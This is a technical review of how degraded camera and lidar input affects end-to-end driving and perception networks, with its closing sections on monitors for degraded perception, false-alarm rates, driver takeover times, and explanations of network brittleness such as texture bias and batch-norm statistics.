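In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, published in August 2026, Tao, Jin and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of their driving models in the CARLA simulator. The models used a camera and lidar to drive 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 kilometres. On each route, they degraded one or both sensors for the whole drive, for instance with mud on the lens, glare, low light or a blocked sector of the lidar's view.

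Their own model, VG-SAF, estimates how unreliable each small area of the camera and lidar data is. It was trained on artificially damaged data, using the location and strength of the damage as recorded by the program that added it. The network multiplies each area's contribution by exp(−η·V), where V is the estimated unreliability and η is a positive constant fitted in training. A second step shifts weight from the worse sensor to the better one, but never reduces a sensor's weight below 15 per cent.

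The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every collision, red-light violation or other infraction:

| Model | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 18.4 | | |
| Lidar alone | | 16.8 | |
| Both sensors, equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

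When the camera and lidar were weighted equally, adding an intact lidar to a damaged camera did not help. The score was slightly lower than with the damaged camera alone, although the difference is within the spread between runs. TransFuser, an established model that learns how to combine the two sensors, did much better. With a damaged camera it still completed 85 per cent of the route on average, but infractions cut its score by more than half, so measuring only route completion would have missed most of the problem.

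VG-SAF scored highest in every condition. It led TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points, but scores varied by about five to seven points between the three runs, so its advantage is less certain with one damaged sensor than with two. VG-SAF was also trained on the same kinds of damage, which may explain part of its lead if the other models were not. The comparison has no results with undamaged sensors, so it does not show how much the damage lowered each model's score.

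The simulator also shows what happens after the first mistake. In one low-light drive, TransFuser classified the gravel beside a bend as road, drove onto it and failed the route. Tao and colleagues observed that damage to the whole image tended to send TransFuser off the road, while damage to part of the image tended to cause collisions.

A separate test measured VG-SAF's path error with both sensors damaged. With its reliability weighting switched off, the error peaked at about 1.3 metres when roughly half of the data was damaged, not when nearly all of it was. The weighting reduced the error at that level of damage to about 0.3 metres. A tester who bisected between no damage and total damage could easily miss such a peak.

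In both closed-loop and open-loop tests, an intact sensor did not reliably make up for a damaged one. Lidar did not help RoboDriveVLM in the darkest images, or the equal-weight model when its camera was damaged. These studies used different models and different kinds of damage, so it is unknown how similar the size of the harm would be in the two kinds of test. The increase of 0.09 metres that Priyadershi and Frtunikj found in heavy fog could mean almost no additional crashes or many, depending on whether the shifts happen on an empty road or behind a braking car. They name closed-loop simulation as a next step, since it would count collisions directly.

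## Whether a system can tell that its own view has degraded

A dead camera sets off a fault code, but a camera in fog keeps delivering valid frames on time. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". The detector returns the same empty list of objects when a clear road is deserted as when it has missed the only car on a foggy road.

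A slow change is also hard to detect by comparing one frame with the next. Suppose fog thickens over a minute, reducing visibility from 600 metres to 100. If a car 50 metres ahead would differ from its background by 100 brightness steps in clear air, that difference falls from 78 steps to 22 as the fog thickens. At 30 frames a second, this is a loss of one step every 32 frames on average, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise between frames. A monitor therefore has to compare the picture with something other than the previous frame.

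### Maps of dirt on the lens

Soiling is the easiest degradation to recognise, because a mark on the glass stays in place while the scene moves behind it. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* distinguishes static soiling, such as dried mud, from dynamic soiling, mostly water and foam, which shifts from frame to frame.

Most published methods train a network on labelled pictures of dirty lenses. The main public source of such pictures is *WoodScape* (2019), which divides soiling into opaque (typically mud and dust) and transparent (typically water and ice), though it notes that water often makes parts of the image opaque too. *TiledSoilingNet* splits the picture into tiles and estimates how much of each tile the dirt covers, so the software can distinguish a dirty corner from a blocked centre.

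Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained nine kinds of network to label every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best labelled 94.0 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with a published accuracy of 87.4 per cent for the tile method. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the tile method's developers used all 76,448 WoodScape images, of which only 5,000 are public.

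Beránek and colleagues' inspection of those 5,000 images is more useful than the accuracy figures. The camera recorded the images in runs of seven or eight nearly identical frames, and the official split puts frames from the same run into both the training and the test set, so a network can score well by memorizing scenes. They made a new split that keeps each run together. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 where annotators had applied the classes inconsistently, for example calling the same scene transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another. If these groups do not overlap, they make up about half of the public data.

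Removing the wrong and ambiguous labels from the training set barely changed the scores, but also removing the inconsistent labels lowered the scores for most networks. Beránek and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of images. Another possible reason is that the test set kept its original labels, so a network that had learned stricter classes would have lost points wherever the test labels were loose.

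Accuracy per pixel is also a poor guide to how such a monitor would behave on the road. Dirt covers 61 per cent of the pixels in the public images, but lenses on the road are clean most of the time, so a monitor that never reported dirt would nearly always be right. Mapping the dirt also doesn't show how much harm it does. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, fingerprints did more harm than mild mud, which is easier to see.

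### Estimating visibility from the picture

Fog leaves no mark with an outline, but its effect grows with distance in a known way. If two similar objects, such as dashes of a lane marking, stand at distances d₁ and d₂ and show contrasts C₁ and C₂ in the image, the fog formula gives the extinction coefficient:

β = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If contrast falls from 0.32 at 20 metres to 0.13 at 50 metres, the fog's extinction coefficient β is 0.03 per metre, which means a visibility of 100 metres. The software needs to know the distances, which it can calculate from the camera's height above a flat road or from a pair of cameras, as in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025).

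The method is unreliable in light fog. If the air is clear but the farther dash is worn, so that its contrast is a fifth lower than the nearer one's, the formula gives a visibility of about 400 metres. Averaging over many objects reduces this error, but the software will still sometimes fail to distinguish faded markings from thin mist.

Airports measure visibility with instruments that send light through the air and record how much is lost. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), a dataset for estimating visibility from images in aviation, describes a camera method that compares the sharpness of edges in the current image with that in the clearest image from the past few days. This suits a fixed camera, but a moving car rarely has a clear image of the same place from the same position. Without such a reference, a network must estimate visibility from a single image. In one comparison that *AIR-VIEW* cites, the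 best off-the-shelf network classified only 52 per cent of images correctly. Taylor and colleagues also tried to recognise the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

Even a perfect visibility meter would not show how well a detector is working, because at a visibility of 150 metres one network may work well while another misses half the cars.

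### Comparing sensors, and comparing moments

A car with several sensors can compare the objects that each one detects. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that does this within a zone around the car. The zone's shape depends on the car's speed, direction and steering angle, so that a disagreement about a parked car in a side street doesn't raise an alarm. The monitor leaves inconsistent results out of the combined picture, and the car can switch to a degraded mode with a lower top speed.

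A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong, but not which one. In Bijelic and colleagues' recordings of dense fog, the camera still detected cars that the lidar missed, so a monitor that discarded every car without a lidar echo would have discarded real ones. Agreement is also weak evidence that the sensors are working, because snow on both sensor covers can stop both from detecting anything.

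A car with one type of sensor can still compare its performance over time by recording the distance at which it first detects each oncoming vehicle. If that distance is usually about 120 metres and has dropped to 50 over the past few minutes, detection has got worse, whatever the cause. This method measures performance directly, but it works only when there is oncoming traffic.

Software can also predict where a vehicle will be in one second and measure the error a second later. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that monitors these errors to detect when their distribution changes. The method needs no labels, but it can't account for vehicles the detector missed, because they have no predicted path from which to measure an error.

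### Confidence scores in bad weather

A simple monitor could watch for falling confidence scores. This works only if the scores keep their meaning in bad weather. A detector is well calibrated if, of all boxes with a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent are right. To measure this, researchers sort the boxes into bins B_m by score and average the gap between the mean score in each bin and the share of boxes that are right. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

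ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

N is the number of boxes, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is the mean score. If every box scores 0.8 but only 60 per cent are correct, the error is 0.2.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, can fail when images differ from the training data. They tested networks that classify whole photographs, using 16 kinds of artificial distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, rescales a network's raw outputs by one constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy on validation images. It worked on similar images, but calibration error grew considerably as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, performed best as distortion increased.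 Five networks gave most of the benefit but need about five times the computation of one, which matters in a car.

The newest test on driving data has more mixed results. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The table gives the calibration error of three of them:

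| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | mAP lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 63% |

Faster R-CNN and DETR became less reliable in every condition, though both were already badly calibrated. DETR's mAP was only 0.28 in clear weather, so its training may not have gone well. Mahin and colleagues take YOLO's low error as a sign of stable agreement between confidence and correctness.

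For a safety monitor, the YOLO row is the most worrying one. Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. When YOLO11m reported a pedestrian, it was right 75 per cent of the time in clear daylight and 74 per cent at night. But the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55 to 36 per cent. The scores on the remaining boxes were as trustworthy as before, and nothing in them showed how many people were missing. (The clear images come from American roads and the others from Switzerland, so weather and darkness do not explain the whole loss.)

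Taylor and colleagues set the score threshold of another YOLO detector on clear days so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering the threshold until misses fell back to 20 per cent produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. For 11 to 18 per cent of objects, the detector gave no usable box even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could recover them. The scores can also be too low. In real fog, boxes expected to contain a real object about 9 per cent of the time did so 17 per cent of the time. The paper is a preprint of work in progress, and its proposed remedy has not been fully tested.

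Networks that label every pixel give a monitor more information, because they score even the pixels of a missed pedestrian, perhaps as road with low confidence. *Semantic Prism* (2026) uses 406 ACDC images to compare several networks trained on Cityscapes. Their calibration errors were about 8 to 12 per cent. The paper measures how well uncertainty identifies errors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The networks reached 0.82 to 0.91, a good result in unfamiliar weather, though some confident errors still received low risk scores.

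A more accurate network's mistakes can be harder to detect from its uncertainty estimates. In a test with artificial fog, *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows an area that two networks got wrong. The less accurate network gave it high uncertainty, while the more accurate one gave it low uncertainty.

Ranking the pixels within an image by uncertainty is not enough to detect that a car's view has degraded. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, compared four ways of calculating uncertainty on top of a large pretrained network. On clear Cityscapes images, ten parallel output stages gave the best uncertainty estimates but were substantially slower than the plain network. Their measure treats a pixel as uncertain when its uncertainty is above the image's median,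 so half of every image counts as uncertain in sunshine or fog. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a car needs a threshold that stays the same from one image to the next.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another approach is to check whether the image resembles the training data, without using the output. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, reduce each image to a short list of numbers, the average activity in each channel of the network's encoder. They fit a statistical distribution to the lists from all training images and flag a new image if its list is improbable under that distribution.

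With Cityscapes as the familiar data, this separated ACDC's bad weather almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. It did just as well at separating ordinary drives in India (0.998) and another collection of road images, A2D2 (0.999). A monitor of this kind would therefore raise the alarm when the owner drives abroad or the manufacturer changes the camera, and the ACDC result may owe much to Swiss streets. Adding fog to the Cityscapes images themselves is a stricter test, because only the fog differs:

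| Visibility | AUROC | Clear images flagged when 95% of foggy ones are caught | P2F, mean IoU | U3HS, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 600 m | 0.68 | 84% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| about 300 m | 0.87 | 45% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| about 150 m | 0.985 | 7% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

How much damage light fog does depends on the network and the task, so a monitor that uses only the image cannot determine it. Schmidt and colleagues, who monitored two networks, P2F and U3HS, conclude that light fog is hard to detect but does little damage, so missing it matters less. That holds for the average over all pixels, most of which belong to large areas such as road and buildings. But in their own test with small obstacles on the road, the lightest fog raised U3HS's false-positive rate from 26 to 45 per cent, while the fog monitor's AUROC was 0.61, not far above guessing. P2F was unaffected. Michaelis and colleagues'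 object detector had already lost a sixth of its score at a visibility of 600 metres.

Averaging the uncertainty of all pixels did worse than guessing. On ACDC it scored 0.30 for U3HS and 0.45 for P2F, so the average bad-weather image looked less uncertain than a clear one. The monitor also missed small faults, reliably recognising a block of white pixels only when the block covered at least about 0.7 per cent of the image. On a Cityscapes picture that is a square 121 pixels wide, large enough to hide a distant car.

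*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared monitors that detect unfamiliar input with monitors trained on actual failures. The first network tested draws a map of lanes from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The monitors of unfamiliar input predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. A monitor trained on failures reached 0.78 with the same kind of internal data, and one that used only the finished lanes and their confidence reached 0.825. For a second network, which plans the car's path, the output was also more useful than the internal data. The planned path, combined with the car's speed and other motion data, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the internal data.

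Unfamiliar images and wrong outputs therefore overlap only partly, so a developer who wants to predict errors should train the monitor on errors. This requires examples of failure, which are scarce in the conditions at issue. Even after the best lane monitor had rejected the fifth of the frames it rated most suspicious, about a third of the remaining frames were still failures.

### Why most alarms are false

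Degradation is rare, so most alarms from even a good monitor are false. Suppose 1 minute of driving in 1,000 is degraded, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those minutes but also sounds in 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it would sound in 95 of the 100 degraded minutes and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,094 alarms would be real. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about three false alarms every five days and a real one every two and a half weeks.

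The same calculation with other assumptions gives:

| Degraded minutes | Caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real | Missed per 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 7% | 1% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 38% | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 1% | 91% | 500 |

The 7 per cent in the second row is the false-alarm rate that Schmidt and colleagues' monitor needed in the densest of their three fogs, treating each image as a minute. Achieving the results in the third row requires a better monitor. A developer who has only the old one can raise its threshold instead, which gives results similar to the fourth row, with a tenth of the false alarms but eight times as many missed minutes.

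Manufacturers have a commercial reason to set a higher threshold for warning drivers that the system's view has degraded. Drivers complain about false alarms, but when the system fails to warn them, usually no crash follows and nobody hears about it. Tesla's toned-down alert would fit this pattern, though the company's reasons are unknown.

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues use a standard rule for boxes that applies equally to alarms. If one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, the system should act whenever the probability of a real case is at least 1/(1 + λ). Acting on a 9 per cent chance is therefore worthwhile if missing a degraded minute is worse than about ten and a half needless reactions. This is easily true when the reaction is easing off the accelerator but much less so when it is stopping on a motorway, so a single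 threshold for all reactions is a poor design.

Information about driving conditions helps more than a finer threshold. In the last row of the table, where 1 minute in 10 is foggy, the same monitor is right nine times out of ten. The software can use a weather report or a warning from a car ahead to determine when to rely on a weak signal.

Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, but it delays real ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* treats this as a trade-off between the delay before an alarm and the mean time between false alarms. In the classic procedure, CUSUM, the software adds up the evidence for a change frame by frame, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and sounds the alarm when it reaches a limit b. The delay grows in proportion to b, while the mean number of frames between false alarms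 is at least e^b if frames are independent. Suppose a degraded frame adds 0.2 on average and the car processes ten frames a second. With b = 8, the alarm takes 4 seconds and false alarms come at least 5 minutes apart on average. With b = 12, it takes 6 seconds and they come at least four and a half hours apart. Real frames are not independent, since one odd shadow can distort a monitor's output for several seconds, so a real system would have to wait longer to keep false alarms as rare.

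### From the alarm to a safe car

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control without urgency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Earlier experiments they reviewed had averaged about three seconds. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels about 138 and 183 metres in the two median times, and more than 700 metres in the slowest.

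These times end when the driver takes the controls, but the driver needs longer to regain full control of the car. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A supervising driver at Level 2 should be faster, but may not understand why the alarm has sounded if the fog is thin.

A car can slow down while it waits for the driver. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a wet road, it needs 105 metres to stop from 30 metres a second. If it can detect a stationary car only 60 metres away, it has to slow to about 22 metres a second (80 km/h) to stop in time. If that distance falls to 30 metres, it has to slow to 15 metres a second (54 km/h). Slowing gradually from 30 to 15 metres a second over ten seconds takes 225 metres. Calculating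 these speeds requires the detection distance for real objects, which most of the monitors above do not supply. A car that slows sharply in fog may also surprise the traffic behind it.

Stopping completely is the last resort. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, with a target braking rate of no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that does not slow during those ten seconds covers more than 400 metres before it stops, relying throughout on the sensors that triggered the alarm. It may then stand in a lane in fog, where other drivers can hit it. The five Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco blocked a low-speed street, but the same response on a motorway would be far more dangerous. Stopping on a hard shoulder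 is safer, if the car can still detect the shoulder.

If dirt or ice is the cause, the car can try to remove it. *SoilingNet* argues that a Level 4 car must detect a dirty lens and clean it without help. Washing briefly interrupts the view, and *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* counts detergent foam as a type of soiling. Heating is slower. A millimetre of ice on a lidar window of 100 square centimetres weighs about 9 grams and takes about 3,000 joules to melt, which a 50-watt heater would supply in a minute if no heat were lost to the wind. There are few public measurements of how much of the view such systems restore, or how often they fail on dried mud or packed snow. A sensibly designed car checks the lens again after each wash and slows down if it is still dirty.

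### What a convincing test would measure

Most of the studies above score a monitor on whether it detects dirt, fog or unfamiliar images. A safety case needs to show that the monitor detects lost performance early enough. The tester first has to measure that loss independently, for instance by placing cars and dummies at known positions and recording how far away the system detects them as fog or dirt increases. The monitor has to detect when this distance falls below the car's stopping distance. An alarm about dirt in a corner of the lens then counts as false if the dirt doesn't affect performance, and a missing alarm when the detection distance is too short counts as a failure even if the lens is clean. The test also has to count objects for which the detector produced no box as misses, or it will have the same weakness as calibration error.

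The second quantity is the time left when the alarm sounds. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second enters a fog bank 400 metres before a stationary car, and its monitor takes 4 seconds to raise the alarm. The car has covered 120 metres by then and needs the last 105 to stop, which leaves 175 metres, or 5.8 seconds. That is enough for the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study who was watching the road, who took 4.6 seconds, but too little for the median driver who was reading. Half of the attentive drivers took longer than 4.6 seconds, so a test should report the whole range of times and not an average.

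A high AUROC cannot replace these measurements. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, used two monitors to reject the most doubtful tenth of the regions that a network had marked in street scenes. The monitor with the better AUROC (0.842 against 0.838) left slightly more failures among the regions it kept (24.7 per cent against 24.5). The differences are tiny and the two measures weight images differently, but the ranking of two monitors can evidently change when they are used to make a decision.

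False alarms need a separate test on long stretches of ordinary driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor averages less than one false alarm per 100 hours, a tester needs about 300 hours without a false alarm. Those hours should include new places, worn road markings, tunnels and empty roads at night, where the monitors described here are most likely to flag an image as degraded when it is only unusual.

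## Why small changes in the image can cause large errors in a trained network

There are several reasons why a perception system may miss a car that a person can still make out in the same picture. The picture may no longer contain enough of the car, or the software may discard a car that the network found. The network may also be brittle, meaning that a small change in its input causes a large or abrupt loss of performance. These causes need different remedies, but they look the same to the driver, and a monitor can warn that detection has got worse without identifying the cause.

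### Lost information and the fixed threshold

A network cannot detect a car that the sensor did not record. Retraining a network on degraded images, as researchers did with *FogDrive* and ACDC, shows how much information the images still contain.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested a large pretrained network on photographs with six kinds of distortion designed to be rare even among billions of web pictures, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. The network classified 57 per cent of the distorted photographs correctly on average. After retraining on the same distortions, it classified 88 per cent correctly, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent. Retraining removed about 70 per cent of the original errors on distorted photographs, so those errors came from the network and not from missing information.

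The threshold can make a gradual loss look abrupt. Suppose the software processes ten frames a second and plans its path around cars with a score above 0.5. As fog thickens, the score of the car ahead falls by 0.02 in every frame. The last column shows the result if the software applies a lower threshold of 0.3 to cars it is already following:

| Frame | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | 0.3 for cars already found |
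|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | kept | kept |
| 6 | 0.51 | kept | kept |
| 7 | 0.49 | lost | kept |
| 16 | 0.31 | lost | kept |
| 17 | 0.29 | lost | lost |

Nothing unusual happens in the image between frames 6 and 7, and the score drops by the same 0.02 as before, but the planner stops registering the car ahead and treats the road as empty. The lower threshold keeps the car detected for another second, but it also keeps false detections for longer.

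Across many cars, the same rule produces a smooth decline in detections. If the scores of distant cars are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, the software finds 80 per cent of them. When fog lowers every score by 0.1, it finds 60 per cent. A benchmark records a moderate loss, although the software lost each of the additional cars abruptly, from one frame to the next.

A detector that suddenly loses an object on the road is therefore not necessarily brittle, since its confidence score for the object may have fallen gradually until it crossed the detection threshold. An engineer has to check the scores to find out. If they fall gradually, it may help to change the threshold or to have the tracker keep objects through more missed detections. If they drop sharply after a barely visible change in the image, the fault lies in the network, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

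### Texture and shape

To most people, a cat with the skin of an elephant is still a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, generated 1,280 pictures of this kind, each combining the shape of one object with the surface of another. They showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their measure, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two objects:

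shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9 per cent and ResNet-50, a widely used network, in 22.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that such networks recognise objects mainly by local texture, which rain and snow easily distort, while shape stays relatively stable. They then trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, a technique Michaelis and colleagues later used for detectors. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent, and it coped better with almost every distortion they tried except blur.

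The link between shape and robustness did not hold up when Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested it separately. They trained networks on edge drawings, which contain outlines and no texture, and then on these drawings together with ordinary photographs. The table compares the results with other kinds of training, using 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture and the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C:

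| Training images, besides photographs | Conflicting pictures classified by shape | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 100 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 of 100 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 of 100 | 62.0% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge drawings | 22 of 100 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings gave networks a stronger preference for shape than training on repainted photographs did, but it did not make them more robust. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting improves robustness because it varies the appearance of the training images, and that the preference for shape is a by-product.

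Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that these networks prefer texture. They point out that the "texture" in the conflicting pictures often included parts of outlines and also filled the background, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives more examples of textures that contain outlines.

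Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from the images. When they smoothed the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy and people kept 98 per cent. When they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, ResNet-50 kept 28 per cent and people kept 76 per cent. But by the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 may therefore depend on texture more than the 80 per cent suggests.

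The experiment is more convincing on the effect of training. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on shuffled pictures, so the original recipe, rather than the network's design, caused much of the weakness. Reliance on local shape could also explain why some cars failed to brake for a dummy in reflective strips, but IIHS had no access to those systems' networks. Shape bias also does not seem to be a useful general measure. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared such biases with performance on unfamiliar images, and according to Burgert and colleagues, neither shape nor texture bias reliably predicted it.

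### Broad gradations and fine detail

The Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad gradations, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on heavily filtered photographs. Networks classified half of the ImageNet pictures correctly with only high frequencies left, which people can hardly see, and over 30 per cent with only low frequencies left, which look like vague blobs of colour. A network can evidently use patterns that people do not notice, so a degradation that disturbs those patterns can cause errors while the picture still looks fine.

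This account makes a prediction that researchers can test. Training on images with added random noise discourages a network from using fine detail. It should therefore help against noise and do harm in fog, which mainly changes the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage classified correctly, averaged over five severity levels for each corruption:

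| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Low contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 67.7 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| With added random noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 57.0 | 71.9 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons in dim light. Adding noise to training images to prepare a network for grainy night scenes could therefore make it perform worse in fog. AutoAugment, which applies varied image changes during training, avoided this trade-off even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes.

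The same researchers also found that training on noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered accuracy in the densest fog from 74 to 46 per cent. This is the best evidence against their account, because the training should have helped if frequency were the whole explanation. They suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because these carry most of a picture's content. Another likely reason is that fog reduces contrast and added noise does not, so the two can damage a picture in different ways even when their frequencies match.

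Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and design.

### Statistics left over from clear weather

Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps their internal numbers within a standard range. It subtracts a mean μ from each number z and divides by a standard deviation σ:

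z′ = (z − μ) / σ

The training software estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the training images, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Suppose one channel of the network responds to vertical edges in proportion to their contrast, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather. The edge of a car produces a response of 18, which is normalised to (18 − 10)/4 = +2, a strong signal. Fog that leaves 40 per cent of the contrast reduces the response to 7.2, which the stored values normalise to −0.7, below the average for clear-weather patches. Using the mean and standard deviation measured in the fog, 4 and 1.6, would bring it back to +2.

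Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values with values from the corrupted images, which requires no labels. They measured the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's errors on each corruption c by those of AlexNet, an older network, summed over the severity levels s:

mCE = (1/C) · Σ_c [ Σ_s err(c,s) / Σ_s err_AlexNet(c,s) ]

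ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 62.2 per cent, and eight images were enough to lower it to 65.0 per cent. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), written at the same time, also reports a significant improvement.

Outdated statistics can explain only part of the problem. Versions of ResNet-50 that store no such statistics still had an mCE of about 72. Contrast in fog also falls with distance, so values averaged over the whole image will correct too little for the lost contrast of a distant car.

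### Misleading cues and missing examples

If several cues work equally well in training, training does not favour the one that will still work in bad weather. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment in which the position of a single pixel indicated the correct answer on pictures of handwritten digits. Networks trained on these pictures did poorly when the pixel was removed.

On the road, such a cue could be the dark shadow under a car, which is common in sunshine and disappears in fog. The clearest example in the driving data is the lidar signal, which Bijelic and colleagues' simpler networks learned to rely on in clear weather and still relied on in dense fog.

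Models that answer in text can also rely on cues outside the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on increasingly blurred pictures. Overall accuracy fell by 12 to 28 percentage points, but on many questions the models gave the same answer at every level of blur, even when the outlines of objects were no longer distinguishable. For those answers, they may have relied on the wording of the question or on what is usual in such scenes. A driving model that relies on what is usual could report a clear road because most roads are clear.

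This explanation can be made to fit almost any failure after the fact, because texture and fine detail are cues too. A proper test would remove one suspected cue from otherwise clear images, for instance by erasing the shadows under cars, and measure whether detection drops.

A simpler explanation is that training sets contain too few examples of rare conditions. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that a million randomly chosen frames would include only about 100 with thick fog. Networks recovered after retraining on *FogDrive* and ACDC images, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the others, because foggy training images also change which cues, frequencies and statistics a network uses. A shortage of examples explains why training did not correct the network, but not what the network was doing wrong. It also doesn't explain why some networks, such as the best ones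 in *LAION-C*, cope with distortions that were probably absent from their training.

### People and networks on the same pictures

In early comparisons, Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised ordinary photographs almost equally well, but that the networks did far worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. ImageNet-trained networks also handled noise and other distortions worse than people did.

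The best networks have since closed the gap in accuracy. Li and colleagues compared 58 networks with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, on six types of distortion. On three of them, including pictures covered with stickers, the best network far outperformed the best person. On the other three they were about level, though people still beat every network on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

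People and networks still make different mistakes. Researchers measure the overlap with a quantity called error consistency:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

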